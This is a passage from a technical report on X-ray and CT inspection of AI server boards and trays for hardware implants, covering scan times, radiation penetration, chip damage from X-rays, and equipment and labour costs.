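After the scan, a person has to check what the software flags. ViTrox gives a false-alarm rate of 500 to 1,000 per million, presumably counted per solder joint. If its joints were packed as densely as those on GOEPEL's board, a 400 by 300 millimetre board would have about 27,000 of them and produce 14 to 27 false alarms. Checking these at five seconds each would take one or two minutes, about as long as the scan. A search for implants would probably produce more false alarms, because the software would have to compare everything on the board, not only the joints.

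### Why finer detail takes longer

An X-ray detector has a fixed number of pixels, so a finer picture covers a smaller area. The Florida researchers used a detector of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. At 49 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per pixel, each view was about five centimetres across. Halving the pixel size would halve the width and height of each view, so covering the board would take four times as many views.

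Each view can also take longer. One way to magnify the picture is to move the detector further from the source, but the X-rays spread out as they travel, so their intensity falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, each detector pixel receives a quarter as many X-rays and needs four times the exposure. *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography* sets a minimum of 5,000 X-ray counts for a clear picture, which rules out accepting a dimmer one to save time. Halving the pixel size this way requires four times as many views and four times the exposure for each, so the scan takes 16 times as long.

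The other way to magnify is to move the board closer to the source, but a large board can't get as close as a small one. In ordinary CT the board turns in the beam, and the source has to stay clear of its edges. If the board turns about its middle, its centre must be at least 150 millimetres from the source when the board is 300 millimetres wide, compared with 25 millimetres when it is 50 millimetres wide. If the detector moves back in proportion to this sixfold increase in distance, the X-ray intensity at the detector falls to one thirty-sixth.

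Laminography avoids much of this problem. The beam passes through the board at a slant, and the board turns in its own plane, like a record on a turntable, so the source can stay close to its surface. Mehta and colleagues recommend the method for flat objects such as circuit boards. *Advanced X-Ray Imaging Technologies For Heterogeneous 3D IC Package Metrology and Inspection* (Gelb, 2024) describes a machine that holds the source 1 to 3 millimetres from the sample, compared with 30 to 100 for conventional machines. Gelb, who works for Sigray, which sells the machine, claims that it is more than a hundred times faster.

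Close placement works only if no tall parts on the board are in the way. ViTrox's machine allows parts up to 50 millimetres above the board at 19 micrometres per pixel, but only 31 millimetres at 15 micrometres and 14 millimetres at 11. An inspector who leaves a cold plate or tall heatsink on the board may therefore have to accept a coarser image. The metal also absorbs some of the beam.

Even with laminography, scanning fine detail is slow. *Advanced X-ray Imaging Technologies for 3D ICs* (Yun, 2024) compares two Sigray scans of the same fault in a chip. At 2.5 micrometres per pixel, the machine covered 7.35 by 5.75 millimetres in 12 minutes. At 0.5 micrometres, it covered 1.47 by 1.15 millimetres in 30 minutes. With pixels five times finer, the scan took about 60 times as long per square millimetre.

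### Recovering the wiring inside a board

The Florida researchers wanted to reverse-engineer a board by using X-ray images to recover every connection in every layer, without cutting the board apart. This goes much further than checking the solder.

Asadi's *X-ray Tomography Applications for Electronics* gives scan times for two boards. A four-layer board that Asadi's group had designed took six views of an hour and a half each, or nine hours in total. A six-layer commercial board took 12 views and 18 hours. Each view consisted of 1,601 pictures from different angles, with exposures of 1.2 to 9 seconds. The machine ran unattended once someone had set it up.

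Asadizanjani and colleagues could compare the result for the four-layer board, which measured 10 by 15 centimetres, with their own design files. They could see all the traces (copper lines that carry signals) and vias (metal-lined holes that connect layers). They could also tell whether a via was connected to an inner layer or only passed through it, because a connection appeared bright and the insulating gap around an unconnected via appeared dark. An inspector would need this information to find a rerouted connection.

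The published times are not entirely consistent. Asadizanjani and colleagues report that scanning the four-layer board took 4.23 hours and 3,201 pictures. Those figures are probably for one view, because six views with that many pictures each would take more than six hours even at the shortest exposure. If so, the whole board took about 25 hours, and the nine-hour figure in Asadi's lecture is for a later, faster set-up that took half as many pictures.

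Reconstructing the images adds computing time. Asadi reports more than 100 hours for about 50 scans, or roughly two hours per scan, though several computers could share the work. The full data for the commercial board took up more than 60 gigabytes. Merging neighbouring pixels in pairs shrank the files without losing the traces and vias, but merging them in fours made the edges too rough.

A bigger drawback for a buyer is that the researchers had to remove the commercial board's components with a hot-air gun. They first scanned the board with everything in place, but the solder and metal ports left streaks and false shading that made automatic processing difficult. Scanning it again without the components gave better results. A buyer wouldn't want to do that to a working GPU board, so a clean scan of the wiring may in practice mean sacrificing the board.

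Server boards are also harder to scan than these two because they usually have many more than six layers, packed more closely together. A three-millimetre board with 24 layers, for example, would have a layer about every 125 micrometres, so a scan with 49-micrometre slices would give only two or three slices per layer. A trace a tenth of a millimetre wide would be two pixels across. Halving the pixel size would help, but the scan would take between four and 16 times as long.

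### One board at five speeds

The table shows how long a 400 by 300 millimetre board would take to scan at five published speeds. That size is a round figure for a large server board and is probably bigger than a GB200 main board, since a tray holds two of those. The last column assumes that scan time is proportional to area. It leaves out loading time, any extra overlap between views, and whether the machine could hold a board this size.

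| Source and type of scan | Pixel size | Published time | Time for 400 × 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omron, factory CT | 3 to 30 micrometres, depending on model and settings | About 20 seconds for 160 × 240 mm | About 1 minute |
| GOEPEL Electronic, factory tomosynthesis | Not given | About 40 seconds for 216 × 164 mm | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| Asadi, laboratory CT of the wiring | 49 micrometres | 9 hours for 100 × 150 mm | 3 days |
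| Gelb, laminography of a solid-state drive | 8.6 micrometres | 27 minutes for one view of 25 × 20 mm | 4.4 days |
| Yun, laminography of a chip | 0.5 micrometres | 30 minutes for one view of 1.5 × 1.2 mm | 4 years |

If scan time scales with area, the example board would take about two and a quarter minutes at GOEPEL's speed, because it has 3.4 times the area of the board GOEPEL scans in 40 seconds. It has eight times the area of the Florida group's four-layer board, which took nine hours, so it would take 72 hours at that speed. This may be too low, because Asadi says that neighbouring views need a 20% overlap, and six views with that much overlap would not quite cover a 10 by 15 centimetre board. Applying the overlap rule strictly to the example board gives ten columns and eight rows of views, which would take five days.

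The Florida scan is about 1,900 times slower than GOEPEL's, mostly because each view took an hour and a half, compared with 3.2 seconds on Omron's VT-X750. Pixel size doesn't explain the gap, since the Florida scan's 49-micrometre pixels are coarser than any setting on Omron's machine. A factory machine can use short exposures because solder joints are thick and dense, and the software already has their locations. Thin, stacked copper layers are much fainter, and separating them takes many more X-rays from many more angles.

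Some of the difference is also due to older equipment. The Florida machine focused its picture through a lens, and Gelb says that Sigray's flat-panel detectors are up to 22 times as efficient as lens-based ones. The table gives some evidence that machines have improved, since Gelb's scan has pixels almost six times finer than the Florida scan's but would take only about one and a half times as long to cover the same area.

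A newer machine might therefore recover the wiring of a server board in less than three days. If a machine like Gelb's could take views three times as wide, at 26 micrometres per pixel, and still needed 27 minutes for each, it would cover the example board in 26 views, which would take about 12 hours. That is a guess based on a scan of a much smaller object, but it suggests that a reasonable range for a wiring scan is from half a day to five days or more.

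The fast scan would take about five minutes for a tray's two main boards, plus loading, compared with nearly six hours of labour for a full camera inspection of a GB200 tray. At the Florida rate, one machine would take six days to scan the same tray's wiring.

### Which implants would each scan find?

A fast scan should show an extra chip soldered to the surface of a board, even one under a plastic cover or on the underside. At 20 micrometres per pixel, a chip two millimetres wide would be 100 pixels across. But the inspector can't rely on the factory's normal program, because it mostly measures the joints that are supposed to be there. Omron says its machine can look for foreign objects, but the safest approach is to compare the whole image with one from a trusted board.

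A chip hidden under another part is much harder to find. *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes* describes a study of how attackers could tamper with hardware during production, which Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) commissioned from the research institute IHP. IHP hid extra chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's main board. According to the German science news service idw, the chips were barely noticeable under a microscope or even on an X-ray because of the board's many metal layers. Solder points and extra traces could reveal them, but chips attached directly to the board with aluminium wires were almost invisible.

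*Stealth Attacks on PCBs* (2024) describes experiments, inspired by the Bloomberg story, in which researchers hid bare chips inside a board and under a ball grid array, a chip package that connects to the board through a grid of solder balls. They concluded that such changes are feasible and "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". The implants did not work, so the experiments are evidence about hiding implants but not about making useful ones. A working implant would also need wiring, which might be easier to spot than the chip.

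These results are a reason not to rely too heavily on a quick X-ray, and a longer scan would only partly help. More exposure reduces noise, but silicon and aluminium absorb so little of the X-ray beam that they can still be invisible next to copper and solder. Software that compares the board with a golden reference would be more likely to notice tampering than a person looking at a single picture, because it could detect faint differences where nobody would think to look.

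A fast scan would probably miss a swapped chip if the replacement had the same package and solder joints. A close-up would be more useful. Gelb reports imaging a chosen spot inside an intact circuit board at a resolution of 0.5 micrometres in three minutes. At that rate, imaging one spot on each of 50 chips to compare with a genuine part would take two and a half hours, far less than scanning the whole board in the same detail. The comparison would still miss a copy with the same silicon outline and connections.

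The slow scan is most useful for finding changes to the wiring. Botero, Wilson and colleagues explain in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (2021) that an attacker could use spare pins and hidden vias to change the connections inside a board. A factory scan that focuses on the solder on the two outer surfaces could easily miss these changes. Software can find them by extracting the full list of connections from a detailed CT scan and comparing it with the design.

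Botero and colleagues also describe tampering that leaves the list of connections unchanged. An attacker could alter the width or spacing of traces so that signals interfere with one another under conditions that ordinary electrical tests would be unlikely to trigger. To catch this, the inspector has to measure the traces. With 49-micrometre pixels, the Florida scan could show that a trace had moved to another part of the board, but could not reliably show that it was ten micrometres too wide.

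## Can X-rays get through the metal, and do they harm the chips?

X-rays from a high-voltage machine can get through a closed server tray, and those from a particle accelerator can get through a whole rack. An inspector could use them to find a hidden tracker or an extra card, but probably not a two-millimetre chip under a cold plate. A short scan is unlikely to harm a GPU, but scans lasting several hours have broken older memory chips, and there is very little public evidence about current GPUs.

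A full GB200 inspection takes nearly six hours of labour, most of it spent taking the tray apart and rebuilding it. If the tray could be scanned closed, a crew would need less than an hour to pull it out, log it, check the X-ray images, refit it and test it.

### The absorption law

When a narrow beam of X-rays passes through a material, each extra centimetre removes the same fraction of what is left. The formula is:

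I = I₀ exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity going in, I is the intensity coming out, and x is the thickness. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material and on the X-rays' energy, measured in thousands or millions of electronvolts (keV or MeV).

The National Bureau of Standards' *Photon Cross Sections, Attenuation Coefficients, and Energy Absorption Coefficients* (1969) lists μ divided by density, which for copper at 100 keV is 0.427 square centimetres per gram. Multiplying by copper's density of 8.93 grams per cubic centimetre gives a μ of 3.81 per centimetre, so one centimetre of copper lets through exp(−3.81), or about 2%, of the X-rays. At 1 MeV, μ falls to 0.52 per centimetre and 59% get through. Two centimetres of copper let through 0.05% at 100 keV and 35% at 1 MeV. The bureau's successor, NIST, has newer tables, but the differences are too small to matter here.

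A machine's voltage sets the maximum energy of its X-rays, but most of the X-rays have much less. The average is often a third to a half of the maximum, so 100 keV is a reasonable estimate of the average for a machine of 200 to 300 kilovolts (kV), and 200 keV for one of 450 kV. Metal in the beam raises the average because it stops a larger share of the low-energy X-rays.

### How much metal is in the way?

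Lenovo's lifting warning suggests that a tray weighs between 18 and 55 kilograms. If a tray measures about 45 by 80 centimetres, a copper sheet of the same area and weight would be 0.6 to 1.7 centimetres thick. The one-centimetre example is a reasonable approximation of the average material in the path of a beam passing through a tray from top to bottom, but it is too low for the cold plates and too high for the fans.

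For board scans, Asadi advises letting 20% to 35% of the X-rays through. One centimetre of copper lets 27% through at 200 keV, so a 450 kV machine looks about right for a tray, while a typical board machine is too weak.

That calculation holds only when the beam passes through the thin dimension of the tray. In ordinary CT the tray turns, and at some angles the beam crosses its full width. For a 36-kilogram tray, that width is equivalent to about 11 centimetres of copper, which lets through less than a millionth of the beam at 200 keV. The inspector would do better with flat radiographs, or with a method such as laminography that keeps the beam at a slant.

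A rack is much harder to penetrate. In a rack that weighs one and a half tons and is 60 centimetres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall, the beam crosses the equivalent of seven centimetres of copper on average from side to side, and about 25 centimetres from top to bottom. If the rack weighs two tons, the side-to-side figure rises to about nine centimetres. Treating everything as copper is a good approximation at 1 MeV, where copper, iron and aluminium absorb the same amount per gram to within 5%. At lower energies, this approximation somewhat overestimates how much the rack absorbs.

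### Why a stronger beam gives less contrast

An X-ray picture shows differences in absorption. At 100 keV, a gram of tin, the main ingredient of most modern solder, absorbs almost four times as much as a gram of copper. At 1 MeV, the two absorb nearly the same amount, so the picture shows how much material the beam passed through but very little about what kind it was. Small parts barely show up because they add so little material.

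The table applies the formula to the bureau's coefficients. The half-millimetre of tin represents a solder ball, and the 0.2 millimetres of silicon represents a bare chip.

| X-ray energy | Passes 1 cm of copper | Passes 7 cm of copper | Removed by 0.5 mm of tin | Removed by 0.2 mm of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 keV | 2% | Almost none | 44% | 0.8% |
| 200 keV | 27% | 0.01% | 11% | 0.6% |
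| 400 keV | 44% | 0.3% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1 MeV | 59% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 6 MeV | 76% | 14% | 1% | 0.1% |

Random variation in the X-ray count limits how small a change a detector can pick up. The Florida researchers' minimum of 5,000 counts per pixel leaves a random error of about 1.4%. A solder ball that removes 44% of the beam is obvious, but one that removes 2% barely stands out in a single pixel. Detecting a 0.3% change with confidence would take about a million counts per pixel, or 200 times the exposure. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the exposure needed but loses detail.

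More exposure doesn't help with real differences between trays. At 200 keV, an extra tenth of a millimetre of copper removes 1.3% of the beam, twice as much as the silicon chip does. A slightly thicker cold plate could therefore hide the chip's silicon, and the inspector would have to look for its solder and wiring instead. Many of the scattered X-rays that the formula counts as lost also reach the detector and fog the picture.

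### Board machines, industrial CT and accelerators

In the table below, the figures for board machines come mostly from manufacturers, and those for the two larger types are rough estimates. The shielding figures are based on the bureau's coefficients and give the thickness needed to cut the most energetic X-rays to a millionth of their original intensity, ignoring scatter.

| | Board machine | Industrial CT | Accelerator scanner |
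|---|---|---|---|
| Highest X-ray energy | 100 to 200 keV | About 450 keV | 6 MeV |
| Suitable object | Bare board | Tray | Rack |
| Finest detail | 3 to 30 micrometres | 0.2 to 0.5 mm for a whole tray | 0.5 mm to several mm for a whole rack |
| Scan time | About 2 minutes | Minutes for radiographs; half an hour to 4 hours for CT | Minutes for a radiograph |
| Shielding | Up to 1.3 cm of lead | About 6.7 cm of lead | About 2 metres of concrete |
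| Floor space | A cabinet about 2 metres long | A small room | Up to about 80 square metres, with walls |

Even X-ray machines for inspecting circuit boards are heavy. Shichiro describes an older Omron model for boards of 50 by 50 centimetres that was more than two metres long, weighed over five tons and needed special transport equipment to install. The newer VT-X750 takes boards of the same size, but its footprint is 45% smaller and it weighs about two tons less.

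The estimate of detail for industrial CT assumes a detector 2,000 to 4,000 pixels wide. The tray's diagonal is about 92 centimetres, so each pixel covers 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres if the whole tray has to fit in one picture. Closer views of part of the tray would be sharper. The estimate of CT time assumes about 1,600 pictures with exposures of one to nine seconds each, as in the Florida wiring scan.

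High-voltage machines also tend to produce blurrier images. An X-ray tube fires electrons at a metal target, and a powerful beam focused on a microscopic spot would melt the target. Spreading the beam over a larger spot prevents this but softens the edges in the picture. *Digital Radiography and Computed Tomography Process Effect on Electronic Device Temperature* describes an industrial system that can image metal up to two inches (five centimetres) thick and electronic parts at a resolution of two micrometres, though presumably not both at once.

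An accelerator scanner, like those ports use on cargo containers, needs something close to its own building. The floor-space estimate assumes a room five metres square with walls two metres thick. Walls facing away from the beam could be thinner, and a buyer could save some space by putting the scanner underground or in an existing bunker.

### What could an inspector see without opening anything?

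A flat radiograph of a closed tray should show an extra card, a tracker with a battery, or a cable that runs to the wrong place. Software could compare the picture with one of a trusted tray if the crew had arranged the loose cables in much the same way. An extra chip on an uncovered part of the board might also be visible because of its solder. The same chip would be easy to miss under a cold plate, where the beam also has to cross a GPU package and a dense board.

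CT is already used to find faults in assembled hardware. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes using high-voltage CT on data-centre cooling systems, large circuit boards, connectors and backup batteries. The scans can show the channels inside a cooling part without disassembly, which is useful to someone who suspects a device in the cold plate itself. But Exponent warns that many features on a board are at the limit of what CT can detect, and that an expert has to distinguish real faults from harmless manufacturing variations. Exponent sells this service, so it has an interest in stressing the need for experts, but its warning is consistent with the physics.

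The best view of a whole rack is from the side. The beam is horizontal, so each tray appears as its own band about 4.5 centimetres high, and everything across the width of the tray overlaps. A 200-gram tracker the size of a smartphone, lying flat against the side of the rack, would remove about 5% of a 6 MeV beam. Software might well detect that loss in a rack whose cables matched the reference. A bare chip would remove about 0.1%, which normal differences between racks would hide.

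A crew could scan racks at the loading dock, while they are still in their crates and before anyone connects the coolant. This would add little handling and would also cover the packaging, where US authorities reportedly hid most of the trackers in AI server shipments. It would be a reasonable way to screen for large devices, but it wouldn't replace a closer inspection.

### What the radiation does to a chip

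X-rays knock electrons loose in the thin layers of insulating oxide inside transistors, leaving positive charges behind. The electrons escape quickly, but some of the positive charges get stuck and change the voltage at which the transistor switches. The effect builds up with the total dose, even in a chip that is switched off. Engineers often measure the dose in rads, where 100 rads is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram.

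Flash memory is particularly vulnerable to X-ray damage because it stores data as electric charge surrounded by oxide. Erasing that data also requires a high voltage, which many chips generate with a circuit called a charge pump. A server has flash memory in its drives and in the chips that hold firmware, including the management controller's firmware.

Dogan, Alam and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits*, tested how much CT scanning flash chips could withstand. They placed 12 unpowered chips 11 centimetres from the X-ray source of a laboratory CT machine, behind a millimetre of aluminium. Eight were an old Intel design with features of 400 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and four were a newer Macronix design with features of 150 nanometres. They scanned the chips at 60, 80, 100 or 120 kV in sessions of 15 minutes,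 half an hour, an hour and two hours, followed by further two-hour sessions. After each session they tested whether reading, writing and erasing still worked.

None of the 12 chips lost any stored data, and their reading speed didn't change. But the Intel chips took longer and longer to erase. After three and three-quarter hours at 60 kV, the erase time had risen from 3.2 to 9.5 seconds for one chip and from 3.5 to 5.4 seconds for another. Both were still within the manufacturer's specification.

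Stronger beams did more damage. After 3.75 hours of scanning at 120 kV, one Intel chip failed to erase a block. It recovered when the researchers supplied 12 volts from outside, bypassing the charge pump, but after two more hours of scanning it could no longer erase or write at either voltage. A second chip at 120 kV lasted two hours longer. The chips at 80 and 100 kV failed later still, and the two at 60 kV never failed. The Macronix chips' erase time hardly changed over 7.75 hours, even at 120 kV.

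Dogan and colleagues also scanned four programmable chips (FPGAs) at 120 kV, with lead sheet protecting the rest of each board. They filled each chip with more than a thousand small timing circuits to measure its speed. The two chips of the older design sped up slightly as the exposure grew, with the largest change at nearly 20 hours. The two newer ones gave inconsistent results. In all four, the change was insignificant over the first four hours or so.

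The researchers say that two hours at 120 kV gives a picture detailed enough to identify a counterfeit chip, and none of their chips failed permanently in that time. But they tested only 16 chips of four designs, and they say tests are still needed to show whether scanned chips wear out sooner than others. The results are also hard to compare with other studies because they are given in hours and kilovolts, and the dose a chip absorbs also depends on its distance from the X-ray source, the filter and the beam current.

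### Are newer chips safer?

The Florida results suggest that newer chips are more resistant to X-rays, which makes physical sense because thinner oxide traps less charge. But newer flash memory has smaller cells that hold fewer electrons, and many of these cells store data as one of several charge levels, so losing a little charge can change the data.

Kumari, Davies and colleagues (2018) found that errors in 20-nanometre flash chips began to increase at a dose of only 100 rads. X-rays caused significantly more errors than gamma rays, probably because heavy metals in the chip's wiring increase the dose that X-rays deliver nearby. So a modern flash chip might still work after a scan but lose some of its data. Drives can correct a small number of wrong bits, but a firmware chip may have less protection.

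*Effects of X-ray Exposure on NOR and NAND Flash Memories* (2016) found no corrupted data in either main type of flash memory after normal 2D X-rays and CT scans. Errors appeared only with stronger or wider beams, and then increased exponentially with exposure time.

The strictest limit comes from the chip manufacturer Microchip, whose *PCB Inspection Guidelines* set a maximum of 15 rads, with a zinc filter, for two families of FPGAs. The company says a higher dose raises the risk that the chip will age, lose its stored settings or fail to program. The limit is a precaution, not a measured point of failure, but it applies to chips already soldered to a board, as they would be during an inspection. Server boards often include small programmable chips, so the inspector should check the parts list before choosing the X-ray settings.

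The best evidence on how radiation affects high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips packaged next to a GPU, comes from plans to put AI chips in orbit. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* describes tests of the company's Trillium AI chip in a proton beam. The HBM was the most sensitive part, but it showed no irregularities until the dose reached 2,000 rads. There were no permanent failures from the dose up to 15,000 rads, the maximum tested.

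That is 20 times the dose at which Kumari and colleagues started to see errors in flash, and more than 100 times Microchip's limit. If HBM tolerates X-rays about as well as protons, the small flash-based parts on a board are more likely to be damaged than the GPU's memory. HBM is a form of DRAM, the usual working memory in computers, so the test is also indirect evidence about the server's other memory. But X-rays can deposit extra dose next to heavy metals, so proton tests may underestimate the damage from X-rays.

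### How much exposure would an inspection involve?

A factory machine such as the VT-X750 images each spot on a board for about three seconds, or somewhat longer where views overlap. In the Florida tests, the first failure occurred after an exposure more than 4,000 times as long. The factory machine may have a stronger beam, but it would have to be thousands of times stronger to make up the difference.

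The slow scans that recover a board's wiring are more worrying. In the Florida group's scans, each view took an hour and a half, so a chip at a corner where four views overlapped could get six hours of exposure. The source was about 20 centimetres away, compared with 11 in the damage tests, so the beam was less than a third as intense. With the same tube settings and filter, those six hours would equal about an hour and three-quarters in the damage tests, which is probably tolerable. But halving the pixel size by moving the detector back would require four times the exposure, equal to about seven hours in the damage tests, which is longer than one of the Intel chips lasted at 120 kV.

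When a large board is imaged in dozens of views, a wide beam also irradiates the area around each view. This extra exposure could add up to more than the direct exposure. The operator can prevent it with a metal mask that limits the beam to the area being imaged.

### Reducing the dose

The simplest protection is a filter that removes low-energy X-rays, which harm the chip without improving the picture because the chip absorbs them before they reach the detector. By the bureau's coefficients, a millimetre of aluminium stops 99.9% of X-rays at 10 keV but only 4% at 100 keV. Omron fits an aluminium filter to the VT-X750 as standard, and Shichiro says the filter and the faster scan together cut the dose per board to 23% of the older model's.

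Lowering the voltage also helps. In the 2016 flash experiments, errors depended much more on tube voltage than on current. But an inspector needs a high voltage to see through a cold plate. Putting the source on the same side as the plate gives the chips some protection, because the beam passes through the metal before it reaches them. Behind a centimetre of copper, the chips would get about a quarter of a 200 keV beam, compared with nearly all of it if the source were on the other side, for the same picture.

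As a precaution, a technician can take the drives out of the tray before the scan and inspect them separately. Buddhanoy and Ray found in *Electrostatic Shielding of NAND Flash Memory from Ionizing Radiation* that erased flash cells degrade more than cells that hold data, so it is better to fill any flash that stays on the board before scanning. Rewriting the firmware from a trusted copy afterwards would repair corrupted data, and would be sensible anyway for a buyer worried about tampering. Lead sheet can protect a sensitive part, as it did in the Florida tests, but it also hides that part from the inspector.

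### What is not known about current GPUs

Public X-ray dose limits for GPUs, DRAM and HBM are hard to find, and so are tests of a current AI server board before and after repeated CT scans. It is also unclear whether a scan would affect the warranty. Factories probably already X-ray many of these boards to check their solder, which suggests that one more scan of the same kind is safe. That is weak evidence that a scan a thousand times longer, or one at 450 kV through a closed tray, would be safe too.

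A large buyer could answer much of this by testing a few trays. Technicians could scan some of them many times at the planned settings, with dose meters attached, and then run them under heavy load for several months alongside unscanned trays. Because the damage accumulates, ten scans of one tray would give a rough idea of the safety margin for a single scan. The trays would need to include every type of flash and programmable chip in the cluster, since damage to a firmware chip costing a few dollars could disable the whole tray.

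## What skill, equipment and money does each inspection need?

Taking a GB200 compute tray apart and checking it by camera costs roughly $430, almost all of it in wages. A fast X-ray of the tray's two main boards adds about $100, and a scan of the wiring inside them adds about $8,300. The analysts' time is the least certain part of each estimate, because published figures for how long it takes to clear a suspicious part on a server board are hard to find.

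### The cost formula

The cost of inspecting one board is roughly:

cost = (machine price ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ working hours per year × scan hours + wages × person-hours + false alarms × hours per alarm × analyst's wage

Suppose a factory X-ray machine costs $500,000, lasts five years and needs upkeep of 10% of its price every year. It then costs $150,000 a year, or $37.50 an hour if it runs two shifts a day (about 4,000 hours a year). aPriori's *Automated Xray Inspection*, a guide to manufacturing-cost software, counts loading, alignment and unloading as part of the machine's cycle. If those steps take one minute and the scan takes two, each board uses about $1.90 of machine time.

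The machine cost per board depends heavily on how many hours a year the machine runs. If the same machine ran for only 400 hours a year, machine time would cost about $19 per board.

### Cameras and factory X-ray machines

Camera equipment costs little enough to ignore in most of what follows. Mehta and colleagues list digital cameras at $100 to $5,000 and optical microscopes at $500 to $10,000. Factory AOI machines cost more because they move the boards and compare the pictures automatically. Technimark's *Inspection & Quality* advertises one for $32,000, and Manncorp's *Sherlock 300I Inline AOI Machine* lists another at $64,995. Averroes, a supplier of inspection software, prices machines that also measure height at $50,000 to more than $200,000. Even a $200,000 machine would cost only $15 an hour on the assumptions above.

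X-ray machines for circuit boards start at about $200,000. The electronics manufacturer Incap (2025) spent nearly €200,000 on one for its Estonian factory. A tender on the UK government site Contracts Finder (2020) valued a machine for checking assembled boards at £189,330. The three-dimensional factory machines that suit a crowded server board cost more. Equipt's listing *Used 2023 Viscom X7056-II* gives an original price of €460,000 for a machine that combines X-ray and optical inspection.

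The seller was asking about 40% of the original price for that machine, which had run for 1,500 hours at Airbus in Toulouse. Equipt does not verify such listings, but if this one is accurate, a buyer who needs a machine for a single cluster and then sells it could take a similar loss. Losing 60% of €460,000 over 1,500 hours is €184 an hour, about five times the rate in the example, but three minutes would still cost only about €9.

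### What a CT machine costs

The best evidence on CT prices comes from government purchases, since manufacturers rarely publish a price for a particular machine. The US Navy's weapons centre at China Lake paid Nikon $639,543 for an X-ray cabinet that takes flat images and CT scans (SAM Daily award notice, 2021). Later that year, NIST paid Avonix Imaging $759,500 for a CT system (SAM Daily, *X-Ray Computed Tomography (XCT) System*, 2021). Queen's University Belfast set a maximum budget of £750,000, including tax, for a CT system, delivery and a two-year warranty (Find Tender, *Supply, delivery, installation, consumables and maintenance*, 2025).

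Manufacturers give wider price ranges for CT scanners. ZEISS's *Industrial CT Scanner Cost* gives $100,000 to over $1 million, and Rigaku's *How Much Does a Micro CT Scanner Cost?* gives $200,000 to $2 million. The cheapest of these machines are probably too small or too weak to scan a server board.

At the top of the price range, NIST ordered a laminography and CT machine from Sigray for up to $2,050,999 in April 2026, according to HigherGov's *1333ND26PNB030089* (2026), a copy of the federal record. In its request for information, which BidNet Direct reproduces, NIST asked for a machine that could resolve lines one micrometre wide because it was for research on chip packaging. Most of a search for implants on a board doesn't need that much detail, though a close-up of a suspicious chip might.

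Mehta and colleagues list X-ray imaging at a much lower price, about $1,000 to $6,000, which is probably the price of a camera that records the image. It can't be the price of a complete CT system, because the cheapest board X-ray machines here cost around $200,000. They also give the same range for neutron imaging, which needs a reactor or an accelerator to produce the neutrons, and cite the same supplier, NeutronOptics, for both. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe 3D X-ray imaging as slow, expensive and high-maintenance, which fits the other prices much better.

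### Upkeep, delivery times and renting

Microvista's *Industrial CT Scanners* has the most complete public breakdown of running costs. It puts the purchase price at €400,000 to €1.2 million and maintenance at €40,000 to €120,000 a year, which is 10% of the price. The five-year total, which also includes an operator, installation, training and sometimes a shielded room, is €1.0 million to €2.5 million. Microvista is a German company that rents out CT machines, so it has an interest in making ownership look expensive.

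The Belfast contract suggests that upkeep could be lower. Its full value is £1.03 million before tax, including optional maintenance, accessories, consumables and upgrades for up to 12 years. If the machine and warranty used the whole budget of £625,000 before tax, about £400,000 would be left for the options. Spread over the ten years after the warranty, that is about 6% of the price a year, though the university may never buy all of the options.

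Microvista also says that a new CT machine takes six to 18 months to arrive, so a buyer would have to order one well before the servers. Its own rental machine comes in a container, costs about €100,000 to €150,000 for 12 weeks, and can be on site within a week if one is available. For a single job lasting a few months, renting is cheaper than buying at Microvista's prices. The rental costs about €50 to €75 an hour if the machine runs continuously, and more than €200 an hour if it runs 40 hours a week.

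A server tray should fit in the rental machine if it stands on its short edge. The machine takes objects up to 1.8 metres long that fit within a circle 80 centimetres across, and a tray of about 45 by 80 centimetres would not fit lying flat because its diagonal is 92 centimetres. Even with the tray upright, too much metal would be in the way at some angles, so the machine may be more useful for individual boards and cooling parts than for complete trays.

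The table converts three purchase prices into hourly costs, assuming a five-year life and upkeep of 10% a year. It assumes more hours of use for CT machines because they can run unattended overnight.

| Machine | Assumed price | Hours used per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory X-ray machine | $500,000 | 4,000 | $37.50 |
| Industrial CT machine | $1 million | 7,500 | $40 |
| High-resolution laminography machine | $2.05 million | 7,500 | $82 |

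At $40 an hour, a three-day scan of one board's wiring costs $2,880 in machine time, about 1,500 times as much as the fast scan. If the machine ran only for the 2,000 hours of a working year, the same scan would cost nearly $11,000.

### Who does the work

Technicians work most of the hours, taking trays out of racks, taking them apart and rebuilding them. They need training on the particular server and some practice, but large data centres and the factories that build the trays already employ people with similar skills. The estimates here use $60 an hour for a technician, including the employer's overheads.

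The X-ray machine also needs an operator. A factory machine in a shielded cabinet follows a stored program, so a technician could learn to load it fairly quickly. Setting up a CT scan takes more judgement because the operator has to balance a clear picture against the radiation dose to the chips. Certification for people who take and interpret industrial X-rays typically involves two or three weeks of classes and several months of supervised work. Microvista puts the pay of a dedicated CT operator at €55,000 to €70,000 a year, or €32 to €41 an hour over about 1,700 working hours. With overheads added, $75 an hour is a reasonable allowance.

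The third job is deciding what a difference means. The analyst may have to identify an unmarked chip, trace its connections, check whether the manufacturer approved a substitute, and order a closer scan. This takes knowledge of circuit-board design, manufacturing and hardware attacks, and for the most valuable clusters the analyst might also need a security clearance. The analyst's cost of $150 an hour is a guess.

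Analysts are probably the scarcest of the three. A company could train technicians in weeks and X-ray operators in months, but an analyst needs years of experience with real boards. Governments and chip companies would compete for the same people. The FBI, for example, planned to buy a Nordson X-ray and CT machine for its Electronic Device Analysis Unit, according to *Notice of Intent* (2026). An engineer at the server's manufacturer who has the design files could do part of the job much faster, but a buyer who suspects the factory may not want to rely on its engineers.

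### How false alarms add up

If a board has N parts and the software wrongly flags each one with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

At an error rate of one in 10,000 parts, a board with 5,000 parts produces half a false alarm on average, and about 40% of such boards produce at least one. For a Vera Rubin main board, which has 17,000 components, that share rises to 82%.

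The table shows how much work follows if an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm.

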